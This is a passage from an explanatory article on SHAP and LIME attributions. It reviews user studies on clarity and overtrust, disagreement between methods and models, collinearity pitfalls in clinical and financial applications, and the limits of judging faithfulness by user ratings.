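| One random case for all absent features | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| A separate random draw for each feature | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
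| Cases similar to the input (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| An altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Cases whose model output falls in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

These figures are odds ratios. For decisions and confidence, they compare showing each variant with showing no explanation. For clarity, they compare each variant with the average explanation. If people called the average explanation clear 50% of the time, they would call a variant with a ratio of 1.52 clear 60% of the time, and one with a ratio of 0.57 clear 36% of the time.

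No variant reliably made decisions more accurate, but the conditional rule, the altered cases and the feature averages clearly raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily. Another result supports this concern, because the odds of a correct decision fell steeply (a ratio of 0.19) as the model's score moved further from the truth, while confidence fell much less (0.80).

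The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit. For the variant with separate random draws, the published standard error implies a 95% interval for accuracy of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. The explanations also contained errors, because a neural network estimated the Shapley values to save time. The network's top feature matched KernelSHAP's only 63% of the time on average for the conditional rule and 53% for the altered cases. These two variants, which the network reproduced least accurately, also raised confidence most.

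### Clear explanations and good test results

Participants found the explanations clearest when the software sampled a value for each absent feature separately, which breaks every correlation among those features. An explanation built on unrealistic inputs can therefore be the easiest to read. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that scores that describe only the model may be easier for people to follow.

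But using unrealistic data does not make an explanation clear. Setting absent features to zero, or drawing them evenly from their whole range, also ignores the correlations, and participants rated both methods confusing. The lead over the conditional rule (1.52 against 1.23) is small compared with the uncertainty in the two estimates.

The usual numerical tests did not predict clarity or confidence either. One test removes the features with the highest scores and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Setting absent features to zero did best on this test, but participants rated it the least clear. Another test adds the top features back and measures how quickly the model becomes certain again. The variant that uses cases with outputs in a chosen range did best on that test, but participants rated it confusing too. This variant also concentrated its scores on the fewest features,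 which researchers often assume makes an explanation easier to understand.

This is a good reason not to use such tests in place of asking users, but it does not discredit them as tests of faithfulness, because a model may work in a way that people find confusing. The chart also showed only four features, so on the fraud data, with 54 features, participants could not see how the method had scored the other 50.

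### Data scientists and planted errors

In an earlier study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) examined whether the people who build models can use these tools. They planted several common problems in census data and watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts income from it. Five participants used SHAP to explain gradient-boosted trees. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can therefore be plotted directly.

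| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Participants who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Badly filled missing values | 10% of high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours came in four arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
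| Outdated data | A question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |

These counts combine both tools, so they are not a success rate for SHAP alone. Participants did better with one tool than the other, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a printed tutorial. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts.

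Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists to test these findings on a larger scale. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less often. The problem continued with later tools. Kaur (2024) describes several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused interpretability tools or trusted them too much.

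### Explanations that disagree

Many practitioners run more than one method and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said the explanations often disagreed. Most looked at the top five to ten features and expected the methods to agree on which features those were, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

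Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. How to interpret a score depends on the total number of features, since two random lists of five would average 0.5 with ten features but 0.0005 with 10,000.

Six explanation methods often disagreed when researchers compared them on four datasets, using models that included neural networks for text and images. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

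Some of these disagreements arise only because LIME's coefficients are slopes and SHAP's scores are not. In the model 3a + b, where both features have a mean of 0, a patient with a = −1 gets a SHAP score of −3 for a, but a LIME slope of +3 if LIME uses the raw values. Both numbers are correct but measure different things, yet 19 of the 25 data scientists interviewed said that a difference in sign counts as a disagreement.

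Recent medical papers still find that agreement between SHAP and LIME varies. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (2026) compared them on five kinds of model. The two methods shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. With a dozen features, lists of five chosen at random would share about two. Random forests had the highest average overlap, 4 out of 5, and logistic regression had the lowest, 2.5.

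Logistic regression came last, which is odd because a nearly linear model should be easy for both methods. The comparison may be partly responsible, since it set SHAP's ranking over many patients against LIME's explanation of one representative patient. In the model 3a + b, a matters most on average if both features vary equally. But for a patient with a = 0.1 and b = 2, the SHAP scores are 0.3 and 2, so even SHAP's ranking for this patient differs from its overall ranking.

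*Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* (2026) used electrical recordings of eye movements and also compared how SHAP and LIME ranked 31 features. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.72 to 0.83 for three ensembles of trees and 0.24 for a single tree. A single tree may use only a few of the features, which would make the order of the others almost random.

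Agreement between LIME and SHAP can also give false reassurance. By default, both break the correlations between features when they alter an input, so they can be wrong in the same way. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (2026), both methods ranked the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age highest, and the paper calls these "indisputably the core predictors".

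### The same patients, four models

Changing the model can alter an explanation as much as changing the explanation method. Salih and colleagues trained a decision tree, a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and a support vector machine to identify people who had had a heart attack. The models used ten features of 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database, and had similar accuracy.

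The SHAP rankings for the four models differed considerably below the top few features. Body mass index came third for the boosted trees, seventh for the support vector machine and last for the other two. Salih and colleagues say that all four models agreed on the top three features, but this agreement cannot have been complete, because only the boosted trees ranked body mass index third.

LIME's explanations for the same person differed across four models, even in the sign of a feature's score. Alcohol consumption counted towards a prediction of heart attack in the logistic regression and the support vector machine, and against it in the other two. Body mass index counted towards that prediction only in the boosted trees. A doctor might take such a score as describing the patient's health, when it describes one of several models that classify patients about equally well.

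As with the retrained multi-omics networks, the differences may come from the models rather than from LIME or SHAP. Salih and colleagues point out that many of the features were collinear, and that a feature strongly associated with the outcome can get a low score if other features contain the same information. They also warn against reading a LIME coefficient as the effect of changing one feature while the rest stay fixed, because correlated features usually change together.

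They recommend comparing several models and describe a method, Modified Index Position, that adjusts a ranking for collinearity. It removes the top feature, retrains the model, explains it again and repeats. If two features are collinear, removing one should move the other up the ranking. In a second example, with 22 features of airline passengers' experience, the method moved "ease of online booking" from fifteenth place to fifth. The new ranking can reveal useful substitutes, but like the remove-and-retrain test, it describes retrained models rather than the original.

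### Whether SHAP credits only one of two correlated features

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*, Salih (2024) states the common belief that when two collinear features are both related to the outcome, SHAP gives only one of them a high score. The reason he gives is that adding the second feature does not improve the model's performance.

SHAP generally works differently. It scores changes in a model's output rather than its performance, and with two features, each is added first in half of the orders. For the model x₁ + x₂ with standard normal features, the marginal and conditional rules both give each feature a score of 1 at the input (1, 1), whatever the correlation between the features.

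The statement holds for marginal scores, but not for conditional ones, if training has made the model rely on only one of the two features. It can also hold under special scoring rules. For example, if x₁ is always added first under the conditional rule and the correlation is 0.9, then for the model x₁ + x₂, x₁ scores 1.9 and x₂ scores 0.1. If absent features take their values from a reference case with the same x₂ as the input, x₂ scores zero.

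The clinical study *Modeling Factors Associated with Smoking Dependence Severity Using Binary Classification-Based Machine Learning* (Korkmaz, Eligüzel and Özdemir, 2026) used records of 660 smokers to predict who was highly dependent on nicotine. It used SHAP to explain a logistic regression with 13 features, several of which multiplied age by a blood count. Two of these, age × leukocytes and age × neutrophils, had a correlation of 0.95. Their average absolute SHAP scores were 0.742 and 0.584, the largest and third largest of the 13.

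When Korkmaz and colleagues added the two scores for each patient before averaging, the combined contribution was only 0.243. The scores mostly cancelled because the model gave the features weights of opposite sign. If both features followed a bell curve, the expected combined size would be

√(0.742² + 0.584² − 2 × 0.95 × 0.742 × 0.584) ≈ 0.26

which is close to the reported figure. LIME showed the same pattern for one patient, with +0.287 for the first feature and −0.232 for the second.

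Smoking duration alone achieved an AUC of 0.678 in cross-validation, compared with 0.652 for all 49 candidate features, though the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who looked only at the SHAP chart could still conclude that blood counts were central to the prediction. Korkmaz and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the scores of individual features, or their signs, as facts about physiology. Their remedy is to add the scores of related features, which works here because the model's log-odds are a simple sum.

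### A warning from finance

Bank staff often work with correlated features, such as the size of a loan and its monthly repayment. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino tested what happens when the assumption of independent features is false. The post gives their own views, not the Bank's.

In one study, researchers generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in the first dataset and correlated in the second, where the median absolute correlation between pairs was about 0.20 and some pairs were more strongly related. The researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset. They compared the feature rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other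 methods with the ranking of the true weights, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

The rankings agreed almost perfectly when the features were independent, but when they were correlated, the median rank correlation was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Some of the three most important features fell out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect on the outcome moved up.

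Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods can hide what drives a model's behaviour. But their test, like the simulations by Ragodos and colleagues, compares the scores with what drives the outcome rather than with what drives the model. If a model had learned to use monthly repayment in place of loan size, the test would count a faithful explanation as an error. The results are therefore direct evidence against a bank using the scores to learn why customers default, but weaker evidence against using them to audit its own model.

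They recommend grouping related features and testing how the model responds to planned changes in its inputs. They consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use with many features.

### Reading a score as a statement about the model

Defenders of these methods can point to the same user studies. Of the 11 data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed, eight found ways to improve the model from explanations of 20 people it had misclassified, and four noticed the badly filled ages, which made the predicted income jump at 38. The model did predict higher incomes at exactly 38, which was a good reason to inspect the data, but it would be wrong to conclude that people earn more at that age. With a small table, a developer who sees such a jump can change the age in a few records, run the model again and look at the original data.

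This defence is strongest when there are few features and each has a clear meaning. A developer can then list the correlated pairs, add up each pair's scores and check any surprising results directly. With thousands of pixels or proteins, no one can check them all by hand, and changing them one at a time may not reveal much.

User studies cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a fraud model flags a payment because of the shop's country, but a faulty explanation gives the unusually large amount as the reason. If the amount is also suspicious, an analyst may find the explanation clear and correctly reject the payment. If another model relies on a meaningless transaction code, a faithful explanation could confuse the analyst without improving any decisions.

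Researchers can learn more by showing some participants deliberately false explanations, as Kaur and colleagues did. If people rate true and false explanations equally, their ratings contain no information about faithfulness. If they prefer the true ones, they can detect those particular errors, perhaps because the false explanations contradict what they already know about the subject. They might still accept a plausible explanation that misdescribes the model.
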